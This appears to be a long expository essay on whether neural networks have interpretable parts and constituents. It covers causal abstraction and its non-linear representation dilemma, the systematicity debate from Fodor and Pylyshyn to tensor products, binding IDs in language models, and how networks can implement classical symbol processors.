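Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a much more serious difficulty. They prove that if alignment maps can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
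2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different patterns.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation pattern that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a place, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation. Because there are only countably many inputs, the map can give every pattern its own real number in every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, which is enough to determine the value of any variable of the algorithm.

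An intervention combines coordinates from different activation patterns. The important combinations are those that no input produces, because the map can be defined to convert each of them back into any unused activation pattern. For each combination, the map uses a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a pattern exists by the third assumption. The intervention therefore succeeds because the predicted answer for every possible swap is already built into the map.

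The hand-built sameness network does not meet the theorem's second assumption, because its first hidden layer has the same pattern for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). An algorithm that counts the 1s and answers "same relation" if the number is even gets all sixteen inputs right, but the network does not implement it in the sense of the definition, because no map can recover the count from the hidden layer. The theorem may have few exceptions among language models, however. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer's layers almost certainly lose no information when its weights are still random, provided that the activations are exact real numbers.

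They tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. Their map was a reversible neural network whose size they could vary. On the sameness task, they used a network with three layers of 16 units and compared three kinds of map. Maps that kept the original units generally did worst. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, the two comparisons were easier to find in the first two layers than in the third. The non-linear maps achieved nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. With the most complex map, even networks with random weights scored over 80%.

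A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order. Only the two larger of the four models learned this task. Yet Sutter and colleagues found a perfect alignment for models of every size before training, when none of them could do the task. The smaller models had somewhat lower alignment scores after training than before.

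These untrained models fall outside the theorem because they do not meet its fifth assumption. They also fail a simple test in which the base and the source are the same sentence. The swap then changes nothing and the reversible map returns the original pattern, so the model gives its usual wrong answer whichever map is used. Requiring the network's answers to match the algorithm's when there is no intervention would therefore exclude the untrained models, but it would not exclude a false algorithm for a trained network that answers correctly, which is the case the theorem is about.

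Alignment failed for one variable, in a third algorithm for the sameness task. This algorithm copies the first object into the variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other objects. The alignment's accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since further tests suggested that the hidden layers do contain the identity of the first object. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

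### Stones and automata

Philosophers had met this problem before. On a simple account, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair its successive states with those of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this account makes implementation trivial. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If we call the first temperature "state 1", the second "state 2", and so on, the stone counts as implementing any program with that many steps.

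David Chalmers answered in 1996 that each component of a computation's state must correspond to a part of the physical system. The causal relations among those parts must match the computation's transitions, including those that would have happened from other states. The stone does not meet these conditions because its temperature is a single quantity, with no parts that could take different combinations of values. A classical computer does, because its memory cells can hold different contents independently of one another.

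The theorem challenges this answer because, with an unrestricted map, the new coordinates have the right causal relations, even under interventions that never happen in normal use. Chalmers could reply that arbitrary coordinates are not parts of the system. But counting only groups of units as parts would exclude too much. Even the trained sameness network would not implement the three-step algorithm, since matching the network to the algorithm required a rotation.

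Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive notion of implementation but hold that some implementations explain little. Their example is a circuit that computes the final answer to the sameness task directly from all four inputs. It also compares the first pair, but nothing later in the circuit uses the result. With a suitable translation, this circuit too implements the three-step algorithm. But "setting B₁ to different" then requires changing the unused result and rewiring the component that computes the answer, so that the answer depends only on the second pair.

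They argue that the translation still provides real control over the circuit, because one can predict the effects of every such operation. That is true, but it only weakly supports the claim that the circuit has a part with the content "the first two are the same". Without intervention, the circuit's own comparison of the first pair does not affect its answer, so the comparison fails Harding's criterion of use. The rewiring gives the comparison an influence it did not have before.

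### Linear maps and simple maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A good reason to do so, apart from the linear representation hypothesis, is that units take weighted sums of their inputs. A unit in the next layer can therefore decode a linear coordinate in a single step, but it could not decode the coordinates used in the theorem's proof.

The Pythia results give some support to this remedy. As the largest model learned the naming task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, though they can't formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task. Allowing only linear maps would also miss the "onion" codes that Csordás and colleagues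 found in small recurrent networks.

Even a linear map can locate a variable in the wrong place. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that swapping part of a subspace may change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. A network with three units shows how this can happen. Unit r is 1 if two objects match and 0 if they differ. Unit p always has the same value as r but no effect on the output. Unit q is always 0 in normal use, but affects the output strongly:

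output = r + 2q

We can now swap the coordinate 0.71(p + q) from a source with matching objects into a base with differing ones. Converting back gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so the output rises from 0 to 1, as it should if the coordinate carried "match". The reverse swap sets q to −0.5 and lowers the output from 1 to 0. Every swap succeeds, but in normal use r alone determines the output, so removing p and q would not change any ordinary answer.

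This example is a reason to combine interchange interventions with removal, and to check whether a swap produces activations that never otherwise occur. Critics of Makelov and colleagues have replied that such cases may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causality. Harding's criterion, however, clearly implies that the three-unit network does not use p or q to perform its task.

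Another proposal is to prefer the simplest map that works. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers achieved perfect alignment only after a good deal of training. Training seems to make the variable easier to reach, which is more informative than the mere existence of a map. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, so we cannot say whether a linear map with 90% accuracy is better than a two-layer map with 100%. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and tried limiting what a probe could memorise, measuring its complexity and comparing description lengths, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never solved the problem. Testing the same kind of map on an untrained network at least provides a baseline.

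*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that causal abstraction is necessary for a valid interpretation but needs a complementary framework. It objects that causal abstraction either holds between two models or doesn't, which makes partial explanations hard to assess, and proposes using distances between the networks' real-valued computations. The objection applies more to the exact definition of causal abstraction than to approximate versions, which already allow degrees. Limiting how much a map may distort distances would also exclude many artificial maps without requiring every map to be linear. A rotation preserves the distance between any two activation patterns, whereas the map in the theorem's proof can scatter neighbouring patterns anywhere.

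### New inputs

The third remedy is to test a map on inputs unlike those used to find it. For the naming task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the model tracks the order of names should work for any names, so this one had probably memorised facts about the training names.

To expose this, the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some respect that is irrelevant to the proposed algorithm. An ordinary held-out test is not enough, because the non-linear maps had done well on new sentences when the names were familiar.

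Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their reply to the theorem. Suppose a child solves the sameness task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the three-step algorithm, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the inner state we identified represents at most sameness within a limited range. A map tailored to one set of inputs gives us no reason to expect either success or failure on the arrows.

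Some evidence suggests that this works for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in 2025 Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in a model's activations, and that these variables helped predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. This goes beyond showing that an experimenter can control a model, because the variables helped predict answers to new kinds of question.

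Generalisation does not remove the need to choose a range of inputs, and the hand-built network shows how much can depend on that choice. On inputs of 0 and 1, all 256 swaps support the claim that its first two hidden units carry "same" or "different". On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), both pairs differ, so the correct answer is "same relation". But with a = 1 and b = 0.004, the output is about 0.002, which means "different relation". The network makes this error whenever both pairs differ but the difference within one is less than 1/199 of the difference within the other.

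On the original inputs, "same" and "the same or nearly so" always apply to the same pairs, so no swap among those inputs could show which content the units represent. To decide between two proposed contents, an experimenter has to find inputs for which the two predict different answers and have a reason to count those inputs as part of the task.

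## Can a distributed pattern have constituents, as a sentence has words?

The parts examined so far stand for single items, such as Texas, a day of the week or the result of a comparison. A sentence arranges several items. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, and a network that only activated a part for John, a part for Mary and a part for loving would be in the same state for both. A classical machine can distinguish them because it stores each word as a constituent of the sentence, and the word's position shows its role. A pattern of activations has no first or third place for a word, so it is less obvious how it could have constituents.

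### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that mental representations need constituents. Their evidence is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have others with related contents. Anyone who can have the thought that John loves the girl can also have the thought that the girl loves John, whether or not they believe either one.

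Classical theories use two assumptions to explain why a system that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The first is that complex mental representations have constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the contents of the constituents and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to that arrangement, as when a rule takes "p and q" to p however complicated p and q are. A system that builds the first thought from three symbols and a rule for combining them already has everything it needs to build the second.

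Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that infer A from A&B. The classical one writes "A&B" on a tape, and that string contains an "A". The network has one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The "A" node is not part of the "A&B" node. The label "A&B" has parts, but people wrote it on the diagram, and the network would run the same way without it. Such a network could have a node for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John".

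They concluded that connectionists either leave systematicity unexplained or explain it by building classical constituents out of units, so that the network merely implements a classical system. McLaughlin still presents the challenge as this dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading each node over many units makes no difference. A distributed pattern has parts, but a constituent is a part that itself represents something, and a single unit in the pattern need not represent anything. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, accepts this but points out that it shows only that a distributed pattern can lack constituents. Ruling out all networks would require showing that it must lack them.

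Chalmers also thinks that the argument proves too much. It starts from a localist network and extends the result to distributed ones, so it is supposed to cover every network. Yet everyone in the debate agrees that some network could carry out the steps of a classical machine, and that network would have constituents. The extension must therefore fail, and Chalmers thinks it does so because it assumes that each concept is tied to its own units. If John always has the same unit, a network can represent John and Mary together only as an unordered pair. In a distributed network, the pattern for John can vary with his role in the sentence.

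On another reading, the argument is about all systems and assumes that only classical constituents can produce systematicity. Networks that carry out classical programs are then no counterexample. But connectionists dispute this assumption, and Chalmers finds little support for it in the 1988 paper. So the argument depends on whether there is another kind of constituent.

### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

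Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguished concatenative from functional compositionality. He calls a scheme of representation concatenative if every complex expression contains an instance of each of its constituents, as in written English and the notation of logic. A scheme is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building complex expressions from their constituents and for getting the constituents back, even if the expressions themselves don't contain them.

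His illustration uses Gödel numbers, which code logical formulas as whole numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the number for "not P" is

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The number 1944 is 2³ × 3⁵, so dividing it repeatedly by 2 and then by 3 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, even though the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder's general point is that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

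Van Gelder believes that connectionists can use functional constituents without becoming classicists, because the classical theory has always required concatenative constituents, which must be physically present in the expression. Newell and Simon, for instance, define an expression as a set of symbols that stand in some physical relation to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise require the part–whole relation between symbols to correspond to a physical relation in the brain, and they require that physical relation to cause the system's behaviour. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, argues against van Gelder that the classical hypothesis does not depend on concatenation, so a network with a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it would be a new sort of classical system.

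Van Gelder's distinction is less sharp than the numerals suggest. His definition requires that a "part or feature" of the whole count as an instance of the constituent. The number 1944 has the feature of being divisible by 8 but not by 16, which marks the 3. Someone looking for the shape of a 3 would miss this feature, but a machine that divides can find it. Whether a constituent is present therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the system can respond to. Units in a network respond to weighted sums, so the relevant features include directions in activation space.

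### Two names on four units

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) developed a method of this kind in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Every item has a vector, and so does every role an item can play. To bind an item to a role, one multiplies each entry of the item's vector by each entry of the role's vector. The resulting grid of numbers is their tensor product, written with ⊗. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of the grids for its bindings.

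Take two names and two roles, and leave out the verb:

John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1)

subject = (1, 1)/√2, object = (1, −1)/√2

Each grid has two rows and two columns, so it takes four units. With a semicolon between the rows, "John loves Mary" is

John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object = (1, 1; 0, 0)/√2 + (0, 0; 1, −1)/√2 = (1, 1; 1, −1)/√2

Multiplying this grid by the subject vector recovers the subject. The first row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the second gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is John. Multiplying by the object vector gives (0, 1), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A layer of units can do the multiplication because each entry of the result is a weighted sum.

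All four units are active, and none stands for John. But John's contribution is confined to the top row, because the vector for John has a zero in it. If the names are distributed too, with John = (1, 1)/√2 and Mary = (1, −1)/√2, each name contributes ½ or −½ to every unit. Every unit then helps to represent every constituent, which is the case that most interests Smolensky.

| Sentence | Four units, names not spread | Four units, names spread |
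|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Mary loves Mary | 0, 0, 1.41, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

When the names are spread across units, the second unit has a value of 0 for "John loves Mary" because John contributes ½ and Mary contributes −½. Multiplying the grid by the subject vector still recovers the vector for John exactly.

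A network can also use this structure without recovering any name. In both codes, reversing the signs of the second and fourth units turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The operation exchanges the subject and object vectors, whatever the names are. A network that performs it on one sentence can therefore perform it on all sentences of that form, including those with names it has never combined, which is a simple case of systematic processing.

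The number of units limits what the method can store. Two dimensions allow only two roles at right angles. With a third role, the items would interfere with one another, as the three features in two dimensions did. Smolensky says such representations saturate gracefully, because adding items increases interference without causing sudden failure. Embedding also requires more units. To put "John loves Mary" inside "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", one multiplies the whole grid by another role vector, so with two-dimensional roles each level of embedding doubles the number of units.

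### From active to passive without taking the sentence apart

The designer of a tensor product chooses the roles. In 1990 David Chalmers tested whether a network could learn to operate on the structure of sentences that another network had compressed in its own way. The network had to turn active sentences like "John loves Michael" into passive ones like "Michael is loved by John".

He first trained a recursive auto-associative memory, which Jordan Pollack had designed for storing trees. It has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The network takes in three items of 13 numbers each and has to reproduce them at the output, so the 13 hidden activations must hold information about all three. Because the hidden pattern is as long as a single item, it can serve as one of the three items in a larger structure. Repeating this step encodes a whole tree in 13 numbers. Unlike a tensor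 product, the pattern does not grow with each level of embedding.

With five fillers each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones, and the memory learned to encode and decode them all. Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the compressed pattern of an active sentence into that of its passive. He used a random 75 of the 125 pairs for training. For the other 50 active sentences, the output always decoded to the correct passive. Training in the opposite direction also gave 100% accuracy on the held-out sentences.

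Chalmers concludes that a network can carry out an operation that depends on structure even though the pattern does not contain separate words. He also concludes that the process is not classical, because the network transforms one whole pattern directly into another, while a classical program would first extract the parts and then rearrange them.

The first conclusion is well supported, because a network that had only memorised 75 separate pairs should have done no better than chance on the other 50. However, the sentences were new only to the second network, since the memory had been trained on all of them. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the memory generalised poorly when Chalmers trained it on a random sample. It attributes this to his choice of code for the individual words, and reports 100% generalisation with a different code.

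The second conclusion is less certain because Chalmers reports no analysis of the second network's own hidden layer. If one could read the subject from a direction in that layer, and changing the subject there changed the name after "by", the network would have extracted a constituent, although not as a separate string. The interchange interventions developed later could test this.

The held-out sentences also tested only new combinations of words in familiar positions. Each name was the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random 75 would almost certainly include every name in every position it could take. In 1994 the computer scientist Robert Hadley examined six models, including those of Chalmers, Smolensky and Pollack, for what he called strong systematicity, the ability to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. He found no clear demonstration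 of it. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued further that the standard feed-forward and recurrent networks, as modellers used them, could not demonstrate it, and that the contrast between concatenative and functional constituents was not the critical issue.

### Can an absent constituent cause anything?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that when a classical sentence is in memory, its words are there too and can affect what happens next. A tensor product is present in a network only as a set of activations. In the spread-out code for "John loves Mary", the second unit is at 0, the sum of ½ from John and −½ from Mary, and does not hold the two values separately. The constituents of such a pattern are in this sense imaginary, so they cannot cause anything. The network could recover John by a further step, but the recovered John would be a new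 state, not part of the original pattern.

Smolensky answers that the same state can be correctly described as a distributed pattern of activity at the lower level and as a symbolic structure at the higher level. The units and weights cause the network's behavior. The symbolic description explains which function they compute, though they need not compute it through a series of symbolic steps. The sign reversal in the last example fits this view. The activations and weights are enough to predict what the network will do, but we need the role vectors to explain why changing two signs exchanges the lover and the loved.

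Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work. As Fodor describes it, Smolensky's proposal is that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees. Encoding a tree is not enough for someone who thinks that only the constituents of an actual tree can explain behaviour. In 1994, Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that networks explain systematicity in a non-classical way.

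An intervention makes the dispute about causes easier to address. Suppose we replace only the component along the subject vector in the pattern for "John loves Mary" with the one from "Mary loves John". The result is the pattern for "Mary loves Mary" in the table. Any later layer that reads the subject now receives Mary instead of John, while a layer that reads the object still receives Mary. The subject component therefore has the kind of effect a constituent should have.

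Someone who edits a word in a classical computer does so by changing voltages, and nobody concludes that words in a computer's memory have no effects. Fodor could say that the experimenter really changed the activations of the network's units, which is true. But if the objection is that lower-level causes leave the higher level no causal role, it applies to both machines.

A better version of the objection is that a sum does not determine its components. The pattern (1, 0; 0, 1) is John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object in the spread-out code. It is also (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), which would be two other items in two other roles. The pattern alone doesn't favour either decomposition, but the rest of the network can favour one if its weights respond to the first set of roles and not to the second. Written symbols depend similarly on their readers, since a string of letters contains words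 only for a system that divides it in the right places.

Interventions can therefore settle whether a network uses a proposed constituent, subject to the cautions about flexible alignment maps and unfamiliar inputs. But van Gelder and Aydede could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a constituent that exists only as a component of a sum is enough to make a system classical.

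### Must a mind be systematic, or may it be?

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection would apply even if a network used its constituents. They regard it as a law that minds are systematic. Wiring up a systematic network shows that systematicity is possible, but the same units could just as well have been wired so that the network represented "a loves b" only if it could also represent something unrelated. The architecture does not explain why we never meet such a mind. Hadley thought it doubtful that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if this analysis was correct.

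The tensor product example illustrates the objection. The sign reversal works for all names because it treats every row of the grid alike. But the idea of units and weights equally allows a network that reverses the sign in the top row only, which would turn "John loves Mary" into an ill-formed pattern in which both John and Mary are the object.

Chalmers replies that the objection rests on the wrong alternatives. The relevant test is whether brains or networks of a certain kind would become systematic under all normal conditions of development. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but systematicity can still be a law about humans. A full explanation would identify a property that makes a network systematic and show that development reliably produces it. Chalmers admits that connectionists had done only the first.

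Classical theories need the second half as well. A program can have constituents and still contain a rule that applies only when the subject is John. Classical architecture makes general rules easy to write but does not require them. So the demand for necessity is reasonable, but meeting it takes a theory of learning or development, and it does not favour classical constituents as clearly as Fodor and McLaughlin thought.

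### Constituents that networks learn

If training produced constituents without anyone designing them, that would be a start on such a theory. Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, looked for them in a recurrent network that had to connect sentences with scenes. A scene contains two to four objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and an arbitrary label such as L2. The network receives these facts one at a time in random order (that L2 is red, that L2 is a block), then receives a sentence such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block" as a stream of speech sounds. It must identify which labelled objects the sentence is about. Because the scene may also contain a blue block and a green pyramid, the network has to store which properties belong to the same object.

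The trained network succeeded with scenes and sentences it had never encountered. To find out how, Monner and Reggia built a stripped-down version and analysed its memory. They concluded that it binds items by multiplying vectors, stores several bindings by adding them, and reorders the entries of vectors to keep some combinations distinct. This method is related to the tensor product, but it multiplies vectors entry by entry, so the result has only as many entries as each original. If all the entries are 1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector a second time undoes the binding.

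They call the learned symbols "latent" because they appear in the activation patterns and not in the layout of the network. They also suspect that an earlier network by Frank and colleagues, offered as proof that a network can be systematic without symbols, contained latent symbols, but nobody had analysed that network in a way that would reveal them. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to establish that a network has no constituents, since failing to see any in its layout is not evidence that there are none.

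### How language models keep Alice with France

Language models face the same problem whenever a text mentions several people and several facts. If the text places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the model has to match each person to the right country. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a common solution in all sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The model adds a vector that works as a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the patterns for each entity and its attribute. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose tag matches hers.

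Their evidence comes from interventions. They estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many examples. When they added this difference to the pattern for one person and subtracted it from the pattern for the other, the models answered as if the two people had changed places, although the names and countries had stayed the same. So the tag is separable from the items it connects, much as a role vector is separable from its filler.

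A sum of item and tag works in a transformer because each token keeps its own pattern, and attention can compare these patterns. If the model had to compress the whole text into one pattern, nothing in the total would show which tag belonged to which item. In the transformer, the patterns for Alice and France are both present, in different places, while the model uses them. In this respect they are closer to the constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded than the components of a tensor product are. Each pattern is still distributed, however, and the two are related by a shared direction, whereas a classical sentence would use adjacent positions.

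Earlier studies of short lists had suggested that models retrieve an item by its place in the order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger (2025) gave nine models longer lists of pairs, such as "Ann loves pie", and found that position became an unreliable guide to pairs in the middle. The models then also relied on the content of the other item in the pair, so that "pie" helped to retrieve "Ann", and on a direct pointer to "Ann". A causal model combining all three mechanisms agreed closely with the networks' predictions.

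A classical machine could retrieve the middle pair as easily as the first, because it accesses every address in the same way. The language models have parts that function as constituents, but how well they function depends on how many there are and where they are in the list. In this respect the models are more like a tensor product, which saturates gradually, than an ideal symbol system.

### Testing for systematic generalisation

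Binding shows how a model handles a given text, but not whether a network can use a newly learned word everywhere it belongs. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with simple commands that a network had to translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two steps. Recurrent networks did almost perfectly when the commands were split randomly into training and test sets. But when "jump" occurred in training only on its own, while other verbs occurred in all kinds of commands, the networks correctly translated hardly any of the longer commands with "jump". The "jump" test is close to Hadley's strong test.

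In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the same words kept changing their meanings. The network had to infer each word's current meaning from a few examples and then combine it with the others. It then matched people's performance on new tasks of the same sort and solved the problem with "jump". It still failed completely on commands that required longer outputs than those in training, and on sentence structures that were not in its training.

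The success bears directly on the demand for necessity. An ordinary transformer became systematic in its use of words because its training repeatedly rewarded this. That is at least the outline of a developmental explanation, although a child's experience is not a series of vocabulary changes. The failures show that a network can use words systematically without being able to build new structures, whereas in a classical system one set of rules is supposed to provide both abilities.

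Not every asymmetry in a model's performance counts against systematicity. *The Reversal Curse* (Lukas Berglund and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent much more often than it could name the celebrity from the parent. It did better with "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" than with "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The model can process the fact stated in either order, and it can usually infer one statement from the other if the other is in its prompt. But it lacks two-way access to a fact stored in its weights, a limitation that ROME's edits also revealed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the ability to have a thought, and a model that represents "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" when it reads the sentence has that ability, even if it could not have supplied the name.

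## Can a network implement a classical symbol processor?

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might carry out a classical program, since the program would then explain whatever was systematic about the network's behaviour. But the claim that a network can implement a symbol processor could mean at least three things: that some network computes the same function as the processor, that an engineer can build a network that works in the same way, or that ordinary training produces such a network. Each claim needs different evidence, and a proof about what networks can compute is little evidence of what they will learn.

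### Computing the same function

The oldest result, from McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), is that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net of all-or-none units that behaves as the expression describes. A unit in their model fires when its excitation exceeds a threshold. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5 is an AND gate, because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are on. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it an OR gate. If negative weights are allowed, a unit with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of −0.5 is a NOT gate.

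Memory requires a loop. A unit that excites itself with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5 stays on once another unit has switched it on, so it stores one bit until an inhibitory signal switches it off. An ordinary computer consists of gates and stored bits, so a large enough network of these units can compute anything the computer can.

Theorists usually ask a harder question, which is whether a network of fixed size can match a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that a recurrent network can. Their method stores a whole stack of binary digits in the activation of a single unit, and two stacks can do the work of a tape. Each 1 in the stack becomes a 3 and each 0 becomes a 1, and these are the digits of a fraction in base four. The stack 1, 0, 1, with its top on the left, is

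q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

To read the top digit, another unit computes 4q − 2, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so the unit gives 1. If the top digit were 0, q would be below ½ and the unit would give 0. Another weighted sum, 4q − 3 = 0.4375, removes the top digit and gives the code for the remaining stack 0, 1.

The fraction needs two more binary digits of precision for every item in the stack, so an activation with 32 binary digits can hold only sixteen items. Noise is an even tighter limit, since an error of a thousandth is enough to make the fifth item unreliable. A real computer's memory is finite too, but one can extend it by adding cells, whereas this network needs ever more precise units. (With arbitrary real numbers as weights, such networks can even compute functions that no Turing machine can, but only because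 an infinitely precise weight can contain an infinite table of answers.)

For transformers, the answer depends on whether the model may write down intermediate steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems that a fixed number of layers of threshold units can solve, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a widely believed conjecture is true, these problems don't include tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. A transformer can track the cups if it writes down their positions after each shuffle, because it runs again for each new word and reads what it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a slightly modified transformer that may write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that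 a classical computer can solve in polynomial time.

These results are all about which functions a network can compute. But a network with one hidden unit for every input could match a processor's answers on a finite set of inputs, and nobody would call that symbol processing. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof goes further because their network carries out the Turing machine's steps. Showing that a network can work as a symbol processor requires a construction of this kind.

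### A memory for triples of symbols

*A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a network that uses distributed representations throughout. A production system is a classical program that applies rules to a working memory of symbolic expressions. When the expressions in memory satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule's actions may add or delete expressions.

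The expressions in this system are triples of letters, such as (F A B), from an alphabet of 25. There are 25³ = 15,625 possible triples, of which about half a dozen are usually present at once. The working memory has 2,000 units that are either on or off. Each unit has a list of six letters for each of the three positions, and it responds to every triple that matches its lists, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. The average number of units that respond to a given triple is therefore

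2,000 × 216 / 15,625 ≈ 27.6

or about 28. The network stores a triple by turning all of its units on and deletes it by turning them all off.

One unit, for example, accepts C, F, M, Q, S or W in the first position and has similar lists for the other two positions. It comes on for both (F A B) and (C K R). These two triples have hardly any other units in common, so storing (F A B) turns on only about one of the 28 units for (C K R). With (F A B) and (F C D) both in memory, 55 units are on. Each stored triple has all of its units on, and no other triple has much more than 40% of its units on.

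This memory superposes its contents in van Gelder's sense, and its capacity depends on how similar those contents are. Touretzky and Hinton count a triple as present if at least 75% of its units are on. They could store about 20 randomly chosen triples before some absent triple reached that level. Five triples were too many when they differed only in their last letter, as (F A A) and (F A B) do. The network could not then distinguish the stored triples from others beginning with F and A, though it still correctly classified (G S Q) as absent.

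### How a rule matches and fires

Take the rule that if (x A B) and (x C D) are both in memory, for the same letter x, the system should add (G x P) and delete (x R x). To apply this rule, the network has to find two suitable triples and check that they begin with the same letter. It does this with four more groups of units:

- Two clause groups have 2,000 units each, one for every unit in the working memory. Units within a group inhibit one another, so only about 28 can stay on, which is enough for one triple.
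- The rule group has 40 units for each rule, and the units for different rules inhibit one another.
- The binding group has 333 units for the value of x. Each stands for three letters, and each letter has about 40 units.

Units that fit together excite each other. The rule's units support any triple of the form (x A B) in the first clause group and any of the form (x C D) in the second. The binding units for F support triples that begin with F in both groups. If (F A B) and (F C D) are in memory, these two triples, the rule and the letter F all support one another. The network looks for such a combination by reducing a quantity called its energy:

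E = Σᵢ θᵢsᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, θᵢ is its threshold, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. The energy is low when the active units strongly excite one another.

A network that only lowered its energy could get stuck on a partial match, such as (F A B) with (G C D). Touretzky and Hinton therefore let the units switch on and off partly at random at first, and reduce the randomness in steps. Finally, they raise the thresholds in these four groups. Every active unit in a correct match has enough support to stay on, but some units in a partial match don't, and when they turn off, the others lose their support and turn off too.

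When a rule has won, connections from the rule units back to the working memory open briefly. The rule's units connect to the units for (G x P) for every value of x, but the active binding units let through only the signals to the units for (G F P). The network turns those units on, turns off the units for (F R F), and starts looking for the next match.

Touretzky and Hinton's system ran a loop of six rules overnight and applied rules more than 1,000 times without an error, with only two triples in memory at a time. When there were several near matches, the network sometimes settled on a wrong one, and they had assumed throughout that exactly one match would be correct. The network also did not learn its rules, because they had wired them in. An earlier version had no variables and was, in their view, very close to a finite state machine.

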